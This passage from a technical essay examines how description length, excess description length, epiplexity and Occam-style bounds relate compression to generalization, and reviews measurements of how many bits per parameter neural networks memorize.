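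With the true labels, the prequential code is 4,100 bits long. If the final network fits the training labels almost perfectly, the regret is also about 4,100 bits. If it encodes new labels at an average of 0.02 bits each, which is plausible at 99.5% accuracy, then 60,000 new labels take 1,200 bits and the EDL is 2,900 bits.

| Bits for 60,000 MNIST labels | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
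| Prequential code | 199,000 | 4,100 |
| Training labels under the final network | about 0 | about 0 |
| New labels under the final network | 199,000 | 1,200 |
| Regret | 199,000 | 4,100 |
| EDL | about 0 | 2,900 |

The data-only ratio is practically unlimited in both columns, because both networks fit their training labels. The prequential ratio, 1 against 49, distinguishes these two extremes but fails on mixtures of them. Suppose someone replaces a tenth of the true labels with random digits. Even with a perfect digit recognizer, encoding the noise takes 0.72 bits per label, or 43,300 bits in all. If learning the digits adds 2,900 bits, the prequential code takes 46,200 bits, a ratio of 4.3.

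Alice and Bob can stop training now, or they can keep going through the labels until the network has memorized the wrong ones too. The extra passes don't lengthen the message, because Bob already has the labels, so the ratio remains 4.3. But they raise the regret from 2,900 bits to 46,200, while the EDL stays at 2,900 or falls. Zhang and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10. With some of the labels corrupted, networks fitted the whole training set and still did better than chance on test images, though their accuracy fell as more labels were corrupted.

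Subtracting one formula from the other gives

regret − EDL = n × (test loss − training loss)

so the difference between the two measures is the familiar gap between test and training performance, expressed in bits. It is a rough estimate of how much the network has stored about its particular examples. The estimate goes wrong when the network is overconfident. Suppose a network has memorized the random MNIST labels and gives 90% probability to its guess on every new image. It is wrong nine times in ten, so a new label costs 5.86 bits on average and 60,000 of them cost about 351,000. If the network was still hedging while Alice sent the labels, the EDL is −152,000. The difference between regret and EDL is then 351,000 bits, far more than the labels contain.

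### Limits of excess description length

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make the network worse on new data. They note that memorization can break this condition, but their proof that random labels give an average EDL of exactly zero relies on EDL never being negative on average. For a network that memorizes, the rest of the proof shows only that EDL can't be far above zero, which is consistent with the −152,000 bits above. Random labels are therefore a good check for false positives in practice, and a clearly positive EDL means the network learned something useful for new examples.

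The average EDL equals n × (L̄ − L_final), where L̄ is the network's average loss on new data during transmission and L_final is its loss at the end. (One printed version of this formula uses an intermediate network's loss instead of the final one, but the appendix gives the correct version.) On a graph, EDL is the area between the learning curve and its final level, so it depends on how quickly the network learns as well as on what it learns. If two networks end with the same test loss, the one that took longer to reach it has the higher EDL. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training procedure as a feature, but it means that EDLs are comparable only between runs that use the same procedure.

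A related measure, surplus description length, subtracts the loss of the best possible model, whereas EDL subtracts the loss of the trained model. The two measures should agree per example as the dataset grows and the trained model approaches the best possible one. The printed equations here also contain an error, a stray factor of n. The total difference between the measures is n times the gap between the best possible loss and the achieved loss, and only the difference per example has to go to zero.

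The paper makes a larger error about how much information one label can provide. Donoway and colleagues are right that one yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit. But they also say that the mutual information between the label and the rule being learned, which is an average over possible answers, can exceed the label's entropy, and that is impossible. Suppose a learner is considering eight equally likely rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" has a probability of 1/8, so it provides 3 bits and identifies the rule. A "no" provides only 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.54 bits, which is the label's entropy.

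EDL also doesn't show how a network makes its predictions, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. One of their toy models can be pictured as a quiz with 1,000 unrelated questions, each with eight equally likely answers, where the training and test questions are drawn at random from the same list. A model that stores every answer it sees, and has no rule for the rest, reaches an average EDL of about 790 bits after 1,000 draws and approaches 3,000 as it completes the list. All of this information helps on the test, although the model has learned only individual answers. EDL separates information that helps on new data from stored details that don't, and memorized facts that keep coming up count as information that helps.

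A low EDL is also ambiguous, because a model that could already do the task before training has little left to learn. *Bits That Count* applies EDL to language models and finds that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one. Sometimes a few bits in a single example are enough to bring the ability out. In a preview of such experiments, Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, cuts the information it needs for a new task by a factor of 10 to 100.

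A network with an EDL of zero can still have learned something reusable. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then retrained on different images. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, apparently because the network had learned something about the images. In other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized. EDL does not measure the benefit because it depends only on how well the network predicts the labels of the original task.

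### Splitting a description into structure and noise

Two datasets of the same size can have the same compression ratio even though a model has far more to learn from one than from the other. Suppose the shortest description of each dataset takes 100,000 bits. The first, perhaps text in a language with an intricate grammar, might need a 90,000-bit program and 10,000 bits of residue, meaning details that the program can't predict. The second, perhaps readings from a simple but noisy instrument, might need a 1,000-bit program and 99,000 bits of residue.

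In 1988, Moshe Koppel called the length of the program part "sophistication". In one common version, the sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that describes a set S of which x is a typical member. x is typical if, given S, there is no appreciably shorter way to specify x than by its position in S, which takes log₂ |S| bits. A string of a million coin tosses is a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings, which a very short program can describe. A string of a million zeros is a typical member of the set containing only itself, which a very short program can also describe. Both strings therefore have almost no sophistication, although the coin tosses can't be compressed and the zeros can be compressed enormously.

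Sophistication is hard to use in practice. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies that every formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any specific string's sophistication exceeds it. The definition also sets no limit on how long programs can run. A secure pseudorandom generator can turn a short secret key into a billion bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. With unlimited time, a program could recover the key by trying every possibility, but a real learner couldn't, so the bits are noise to it.

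Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore add a time limit. They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a dataset X, and generate new ones, within a time T. From these they take the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. The epiplexity is |P*|. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that remains unpredictable. For the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy is nearly maximal and the epiplexity almost zero.

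They illustrate the split with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule about each cell and its neighbors. The task is to predict a row after 48 steps from the starting row. Every rule is a tiny program, so with unlimited time there would be almost nothing to describe beyond the starting row. Under a time limit, the rules differ greatly. Language models learned rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, almost at once, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. The models made no progress on rule 30, which looks random, so entropy was high and epiplexity negligible. On rule 54, which produces complicated but partly predictable patterns, they kept improving, and epiplexity was high.

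More computing power can reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, a model that could work through the intermediate steps did worse than one that predicted the final row directly, until it had enough computation. Its description length then dropped abruptly, probably because it had found the simple rule. With less computation, the best available program was longer, probably a collection of facts about patterns and how they collide. High epiplexity can therefore mean that a model has learned many useful shortcuts but missed the underlying rule.

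Epiplexity can also include memorized text. If a source keeps repeating one sentence, the best program for it contains that sentence, and the bits used to store the sentence count toward epiplexity, just as recurring quiz answers count toward EDL.

### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the program's length from the loss curve. For example, a model might read a billion tokens once, with its loss falling evenly from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first 200 million and then staying at 3. The area between the curve and its final level is a triangle of 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, which is the estimate of what the model has learned. The other 3 billion bits are residue. For a given amount of computation, Finzi and colleagues then look for the combination of model size and training data that gives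 the smallest total.

This area is the prequential regret of a single pass. It is also close to the EDL, because a model that sees each example only once usually has similar losses on training and test data. Repeated passes would make this estimate wrong. On the random MNIST labels, which have no structure, the regret after many passes would give an estimate of 199,000 bits of structure.

The estimate isn't rigorous even for one pass. It subtracts one upper limit on a description length from another, and the result needn't be an upper limit on anything. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that avoids both problems. Alice and Bob each have a copy of a student model, which generates possible training examples from shared random numbers. Alice also has a teacher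 model trained on real data. She uses the teacher to choose one of the examples and sends Bob only its number, and both then train their copies of the student on that example. When the student's predictions already match the teacher's, almost any example will do, so the message is very short.

The resulting code describes the student exactly, but it is a lossy description of the teacher. For transformers with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues found that this code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. They also found that larger models can need fewer bits than smaller ones at the same level of performance, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. But when they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing as the model memorized them, so even a rigorous count of the bits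 in a model includes whatever it has memorized.

Finzi and colleagues used this method to compare web text, records of chess games and small images, with models of up to 160 million weights. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total but had the lowest epiplexity, and more than 99% of their information was random detail such as exact pixel values. (The paper gives the size of each dataset as 5 billion tokens in the main text but 1 billion in the chart's caption.) Qiu and colleagues likewise found more learnable structure in text than in images, and little in random or endlessly repeating strings. A repeating string would have by far the highest compression ratio of the four, so a higher compression ratio doesn't mean there is more to learn.

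The numbers also depend on the data's format. When Finzi and colleagues extrapolated to a trillion tokens from published scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, text again had the highest epiplexity. But representing images with a vocabulary of learned visual codes instead of pixels raised their epiplexity considerably. The codes probably let a model devote less of its effort to fine detail. Some of the difference between text and images may therefore come from the format.

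Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity will help people choose training data that prepare a model for unfamiliar tasks, and they have some evidence for this. They trained one model on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and another with the position first. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and gave a higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the model from the higher-epiplexity data was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but the two models did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles. In a separate comparison, a method of selecting training text for a language model raised both epiplexity and scores on other tasks.

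These are only a few comparisons, and the paper warns that epiplexity doesn't guarantee success out of distribution. It measures how much structure a model has extracted, whether or not that structure is relevant to a new task.

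## What a short description guarantees about new data

A classifier that has a short description and makes few errors on its training data will probably make few errors on new data from the same source. This is a theorem that gives an explicit bound on the new errors, and its proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works or was found. It is the best support for linking compression to generalization, though the guarantee is narrower than it first looks.

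### The Occam bound

If someone chooses a single classifier before seeing any data, and it gets a fraction p of all new cases wrong, its error rate on n independent training examples from the same source should be close to p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the training error is at least t below p is at most e^(−2nt²). With 60,000 examples, the chance that it is at least one percentage point below p is at most about six in a million.

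Training, though, chooses a classifier after seeing the data, by searching a huge number of them for one that fits, and some bad ones will fit by luck. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get all ten right.

The remedy is to spread a small permitted risk of failure, δ, over all the classifiers, with larger shares for those that have shorter descriptions. This takes a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Of all endless strings of bits, a fraction 2^(−L) start with a given codeword of L bits. No string can start with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1. The derivation then has three steps:

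1. Allow a classifier with an L-bit description to fail with probability δ × 2^(−L).
2. Choose t so that Hoeffding's limit equals this share, e^(−2nt²) = δ × 2^(−L), and solve for t.
3. Add up the shares. The chance that at least one classifier fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which is at most δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the code satisfies

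test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where test error means the error rate on new cases from the source. The inequality holds for all the classifiers at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. Researchers call it the Occam bound, after Occam's razor.

A classifier of 8,000 bits trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits with no training errors has a test error of at most 21.5%, at δ = 0.05. For a classifier of 199,000 bits, which is enough to store random labels for every image, the bound is 107%, so there is no guarantee.

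| Length of the classifier in bits | Occam bound | Sharper bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| 8,000 | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| 50,000 | 53.7% | 43.9% |
| 199,000 | 107% | 90% |

The last column uses an exact probability instead of Hoeffding's inequality. A classifier with test error p gets all n training examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting that equal to δ × 2^(−L) gives the sharper bound. At 199,000 bits the bound is 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten digits, because a code of that length can fit any set of training labels perfectly. A perfect fit at that length is therefore no evidence that the classifier will do well on new data.

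The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise someone could define a code in which the single bit 1 stands for the whole list of training labels. Arora (2021), in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, stresses that this requirement applies to the compression method and to any random choices it makes.

The prequential code for MNIST breaks this rule in a less obvious way. Putting its 4,100 bits into the formula gives a test error of at most 15.4%, but Bob can decode Alice's message only because he already has the training images. Given those images, a few bits could describe a classifier that reads a digit correctly if the image is one of Bob's and gives a wrong answer otherwise. It would have no training errors and a test error of 100%.

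Arora also gives a legitimate use of background knowledge. When researchers try many designs on the same held-out images, their designs may come to fit those images. To bound this overfitting for ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 20 million weights, Arora describes it in 190 words, or about 2,500 bits. The description is written for an expert who has ImageNet's training images but whose knowledge ends in 2012, when the held-out images were first assembled. Arora estimates the overfitting at under 7%. The formula above would give about 13% for 50,000 held-out images, so Arora probably used a sharper inequality. Because the expert already has the training images, the network could memorize all of them without lengthening its description.

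### Image classifiers

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing. For a long time, every bound for a realistic neural network was vacuous. The formula shows why, since it gives a bound of about 1,360% for a network with a million 32-bit weights trained on MNIST.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) got the first useful generalization bound for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. They shrank a version of MobileNet, a network built for devices with little computing power, from 5.93 megabytes to 452 kilobytes by pruning two-thirds of its weights and quantizing the rest.

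They saved another 102 kilobytes with a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). This type of bound covers a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one, and replaces L ln 2 with the divergence of that distribution from a prior fixed in advance. As in the bits-back code, the saving comes from specifying the weights no more precisely than necessary.

For a pruned network with an effective size of 350 kilobytes, Zhou and colleagues could guarantee an error rate below 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The simple formula adds about 91 percentage points to a training error of 35%, so its limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The network got about 40% of validation images wrong, so the 96.5% guarantee was very loose. On MNIST, the same method gave a limit of 46% for a network with an effective size of 6.23 kilobytes. The method could not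 give a useful guarantee for AlexNet or VGG-16, networks with 61 million and 128 million weights.

### Language models

Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a known range, but a language model's loss on a token has no upper limit, because the model may give the actual next token a probability close to zero. The usual fix is to mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. If uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes up a tenth of the mixture, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits.

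The other difficulty is that the derivation above needs independent examples, and the tokens in a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore counted each document as one example. That left far fewer examples than weights, so they had to compress the model drastically. They used the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), but trained only a much smaller set of numbers that determined the changes to the weights. The resulting upper limit on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

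*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example. It uses Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each step of a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. Having over a trillion examples instead of millions allows much longer descriptions, so quantizing an ordinary pretrained model compressed it enough. In the table, top-1 error is how often the model's most likely next token is wrong.

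| Model | One example is | Limit, bits per token | Guessing | Limit, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, uncompressed training | a document | 70.76 | 15.62 | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, drastic compression | a document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 small, quantized | a token | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | a token | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights, 2 bits each | a token | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
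| Llama 2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | a token | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The largest Llama 2 model has the weakest guarantee, although it predicts text best. With two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the Occam formula adds about 6 percentage points to the smallest model's top-1 error and about 20 to the largest model's.

Document-level and token-level limits also differ in that the first apply to new documents, while the second apply to new next tokens in contexts that already occur in the data. A token-level limit covers the average loss when the next token for each context is drawn afresh from the same source. If the data contain "she poured herself a cup of tea", the fresh token after "cup of" might be "coffee", but the words before it stay the same. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still requires generalization, because many tokens could follow most contexts, and a model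 that remembered only the one it saw would do badly. Their argument is weaker where the next token is almost certain, as in the middle of a famous poem, because a model that has memorized the poem does as well as any other.

They also applied their bound to Markov chains, which are close to lookup tables. Each chain records how often each token follows the previous k tokens. With one token of context, the bound was 10.5 bits. It rose to 15.3 with two tokens, barely better than guessing, and to 22.4 with four, because the table had grown so long. For a quantized GPT-2 restricted to the same contexts, the bound fell from 11.1 bits with one token to 9.0 with two and 7.9 with four. This is good evidence that GPT-2 stores information about longer contexts far more compactly than a table does.

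Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, looked at models that get the best performance from a given amount of computation, which takes about 20 training tokens per weight. They used an inequality that takes into account how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term in their bound is then proportional to L/n instead of its square root, which matters because L/n is well below 1. In their example with three bits per weight, the loss on fresh tokens exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. The training loss itself is about 2.9 bits, and guessing costs about 15.6. They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of public models, at four bits per weight, and it improved as the models grew. (They left out the largest, with 12 billion weights, because it didn't quantize properly.)

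If the number of bits per weight and tokens per weight is fixed, the largest term can't shrink as models grow. The improvement came from the smaller terms, which account for the variation in the loss and the damage done by quantization. Qiu and colleagues removed this obstacle with their requential code, whose length doesn't depend on the number of weights. For compute-optimal models, the code takes only about one bit per weight. In the 2025 formula, going from four bits per weight to one would cut the largest term from about 2.2 bits per token to 0.5. For models with a billion or more weights, their bound is tighter than the one from 4-bit quantization, even assuming quantization does no damage, and it keeps tightening as models grow.

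*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression bounds to a kind of training done after pretraining, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for answers that pass an automatic check. The description length includes only the bits needed to describe how this training changed the weights, since the receiver already has the pretrained model. Anything the pretrained model had memorized therefore adds nothing to the length. Because the code must be fixed in advance, the problems also should not have been in the pretraining data, which is hard to guarantee for problems from the public web.

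### A bound based on regret

All of these bounds require compressing the network. Yang and colleagues try to avoid that by using the prequential regret, which they calculate from the training run alone. Their first theorem states that the regret is, on average, at least the length of the trained weights in a code that gives short codewords to the weights the training procedure is most likely to produce from the given images.

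The theorem assumes, roughly, that the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as anyone could from the images, the final weights and the training procedure alone. Yang and colleagues say that nobody can check this assumption directly, and that it fails under strong memorization, when the weights almost completely determine the labels.

Their second theorem uses the regret to bound test errors, but it has the same problem as Bob's list because the code depends on which images were used for training. They fix this by making each description also name the m training examples among all m + n training and test examples. This is valid, but the extra information makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

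A case with four training examples and two test examples is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a classifier is right on all four training examples and wrong on both test examples. There are 15 ways to choose two test examples out of six, so a random split would put both errors in the test set with probability 1/15. The theorem excludes an outcome only if its probability is below

(δ/2) × (1/15) × 2^(−2R/δ)

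where R is the expected regret. With δ = 0.05 and a regret of zero, this threshold is 1/600, and any positive regret lowers it further. Since 1/15 is above the threshold, the theorem allows both test labels to be wrong.

The same happens at every size. There are C(m+n, m) ways to choose the training examples. With no training errors, the probability that all n errors fall in the test set is 1/C(m+n, m), and the threshold is always that probability times a factor less than 1. Training errors only raise the probability. The theorem therefore never guarantees a test error below 100%, however small the regret. Yang and colleagues' version for training procedures with random elements fails for the same reason.

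In their experiments, they trained 540 networks, with 56 to 110 layers, on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the batch size, the random seed and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Among the networks that reached 85% accuracy on their training images, the regret per image had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training performance, measured by either loss or errors. The best of the six rival measures had correlations of 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors, and an estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The relationship with regret was similarly strong in another 99 networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

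Some of this correlation is built in. Rearranging the earlier identity for regret and EDL gives

regret per example = (test loss − training loss) + EDL per example

so the regret contains the very gap it is supposed to predict. The last part of the prequential code covers about 13% of the images, and the network that encodes it has trained only on the other 87%, so its loss there is nearly a test loss. The regret looks like a good way to estimate the gap when there is no separate test set. The correlation is much weaker evidence that a short description is what makes a network generalize.

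### What a valid bound leaves open

A valid bound limits the average error on data from the same source. An average error of 20% on handwritten digits could mean scattered mistakes or a classifier that gets every 4 and every 9 wrong. The bound applies to the compressed model, which may behave differently from the original. The difference was large for the GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text, and is probably small for a well-quantized Llama 2.

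The only facts about a classifier that the proof uses are its length and its number of training errors, so the bound doesn't depend on how the classifier works. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so ten images in pure black and white take 7,840 bits. A classifier of about 8,000 bits could therefore consist of ten stored training images and a short instruction to find the closest match. Another classifier of the same length might analyze strokes and loops. If both made the same number of training errors, they would get the same guarantee.

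A good bound doesn't rule out that a language model has stored training examples. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights at two bits each takes up 1.75 gigabytes, enough space for the complete text of 1,750 one-megabyte books. Lotfi and colleagues overstated their results in 2023 when they wrote that these disprove the claim that larger language models are simply better at regurgitating their training data. Their bounds hardly changed with size, from 12.12 bits per token at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million, and they applied to heavily compressed models.

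The guarantee covers only new data from the same distribution as the training data, because Hoeffding's inequality relates training error to test error only under that condition. If someone inverts the colors of the digits, a classifier with a proven error limit of 8.8% could get every digit wrong without contradicting the theorem. A short rule may still work on the inverted images, but the bound gives no reason to expect it to, and which rules count as short depends on the code used to describe them.

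A loose or failed bound is not a sign of memorization. In the 2023 experiments, the GPT-2 model trained without special compression had a useless bound of 70.76 bits per token, yet it needed only 4.35 bits per token on held-out text. The drastically compressed model, which had the best bound, needed 10.53. The 70.76-bit bound failed because nobody had found a short enough description of the model, and one may still exist.

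Memorization makes networks harder to compress. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network which does much better on its training examples than on new ones must carry information about which examples it saw, so its description can't be arbitrarily short. They also pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Removing half the weights had essentially no effect on any network's training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Past that point, accuracy fell faster in networks trained with more random labels. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for GPT-2 models trained on sequences of integers. As the quantization became coarser, the models' recall of random sequences declined much sooner than their recall of sequences that followed a short formula. Both experiments compare models that differ only in their training data. Without such a comparison,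 a single model's long description could reflect stored examples, a complicated rule or a poor compressor.

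## Measuring how much a model stores about its examples

One way around this ambiguity is to measure how much the model shortens the description of each training example, without counting the model's own description. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) compare an example's code length under a reference model, which represents general knowledge of that kind of data, with its code length when the trained model is also available. They call the difference unintended memorization.

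Their formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute, so in practice they use the probabilities that the two models give to the example x:

memorized bits = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_model(x))

The first term is the code length of x under the reference model. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the code length of x under whichever of the two models predicts x better. If the trained model predicts x worse than the reference model does, the result is zero.

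Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The code for the bicycle shed is 4071", with one token for each word and each digit, and the two models need these numbers of bits:

| | Words | Digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing among 2,048 tokens | 77 | 44 | 121 |
| Reference model | 30 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 28 | 1 | 29 |

The reference model predicts English well and predicts that digits will follow, but it can't predict which ones. The drop from 121 bits to 43.3 therefore counts as generalization, and the drop from 43.3 to 29 as memorization. Of those 14.3 memorized bits, 12.3 are in the digits. This measure gives a figure for each example, whereas the difference between regret and EDL covers a whole dataset.

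The formula can also miss stored information, because it uses a single model for the whole string. For example, a smaller trained model might have stored the code but be worse at English, needing 44 bits for the words and 1 for the digits. Its total of 45 bits is more than the reference model's 43.3, so the formula gives zero. An encoding that could switch models partway through the sentence would still capture the 12.3 bits.

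### Random strings

To find the most a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the reference, uniform guessing, takes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model encodes one of these strings in 204 bits, it has stored 500 bits about that string.

"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" reports training transformers of up to about 20 million parameters (essentially weights) for a million steps each, on larger and larger datasets. The amount a model stored grew with the dataset, then levelled off at a limit proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A 20-million-parameter model would therefore hold about 72 million bits, or 102,000 complete strings.

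Going from 16 bits per weight to 32 doubled the size of a model's file but raised its capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues report at the same precision. They also tested 1,024 random strings held out of training. The formula gave less than 0.25 bits for each of these, so the stored bits were specific to the training strings. But the result depended on how long the model was trained. It had stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.62 after 64,000, and the figure was still rising slowly at 256,000.

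### Why other experiments give other numbers

Other researchers have measured values from 0.5 bits per parameter upward. These values vary partly because they gave their models different things to store.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The wording usually changed each time a person came up, so the models had to learn the facts rather than a fixed sentence. Counting only the bits needed to specify the facts, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

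Rounding the weights of trained models to 8 bits each lost none of the stored facts, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Irrelevant training text had a larger effect than rounding. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored one-twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so a model may store far more about text that it can recognize as coming from a good source.

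In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, training it on each fact up to 40,000 times. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width, which seems to refute the claim that models store a fixed number of bits per parameter.

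The main analysis by Basareh and colleagues overstates how much the model stores per parameter because it leaves out the embedding table, where the model keeps a separate list of numbers for each entity. For the largest set, of 49,920 facts, the rest of the network had 4,617 parameters. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, which would be 152 bits for each of those parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the table, which made up 99% of the model at that size. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues get 0.72 to 1.80 bits per parameter for the five smallest sets and 2.04 to 2.19 for the six largest, with signs of levelling off. Their careful attempt to beat the earlier figures therefore gave a result close to Allen-Zhu and Li's.

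Basareh and colleagues' point about tuning is still valid. Some of their datasets had regularities, such as a sibling relation that always holds in both directions. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, these datasets needed networks as wide as those needed for random facts. With more thorough tuning, narrower networks were enough. Whether the networks used a simple rule depended on training settings unrelated to the rule.

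Two further studies got much lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers that had to store a random label for each pair of numbers, and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues used a similar task, with two inputs and one output, so some of the difference probably comes from training.

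*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used 100,000 strings of 100 random bits each, and made some far more common than others. Capacity was again proportional to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for 12-layer models. The paper's count is rougher, though, because a string counts for 100 bits once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, and for nothing before that. A model that predicts each bit with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time, has stored about 53 bits of the string. The count is therefore too high for some strings above the threshold, and it omits whatever the model has stored about strings below it.

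The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the kind of layer the parameters are in. Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when it modified the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and 2.03 when it modified the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In *Memory 2*, a blog post about toy networks, Liu found about 2.4 bits per parameter in a two-layer MLP and 1 bit in a purely linear network.

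An adapter attached to a network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to give any token a high probability. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that scaled up the outputs, the figure rose to 3.23, higher than on a pretrained model with the same addition. The low first figure is therefore not evidence that an adapter needs a pretrained model to build on.

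Capacity here means the most that models of a given design have stored of a given kind of data under a given training procedure, which is how Song and Ye explicitly define it. Better training can raise this figure, so a low measurement is poor evidence that a model has no room for something. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate a model's size to how much factual knowledge it stores. That range seems reasonable for facts that appear very often in training, but it is probably too high for rare ones, given what Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts that appeared 100 times.

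### Ordinary text

Unlike random strings, ordinary text has patterns that many passages share, and a model can learn them. Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, after removing every duplicate. The models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they had roughly reached their capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorization fell and the models began to predict new passages better.

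The loss on new passages followed a curve known as double descent, in which errors fall, rise to a peak, and fall again. The peak came when the dataset contained about as many bits as the model could store. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalize. This is the best experimental support for the idea that limited space forces a model to abstract.

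However, part of the measured decline in memorization may come from the formula. The small models in these experiments are worse at English than a large reference model. As the dataset grows, more passages will be like the bicycle-shed sentence with the weaker model, where storing a detail doesn't make up for predicting everything else poorly.

A model can generalize before it fills its capacity. Song and Ye found small transformers that generalized at once on an arithmetic task, even though they had room to memorize all the training examples. Morris and colleagues wrote in their original abstract that "grokking" begins when capacity fills. Grokking usually means generalizing long after fitting a fixed training set, not generalizing because the training set is bigger. The word does not appear in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*

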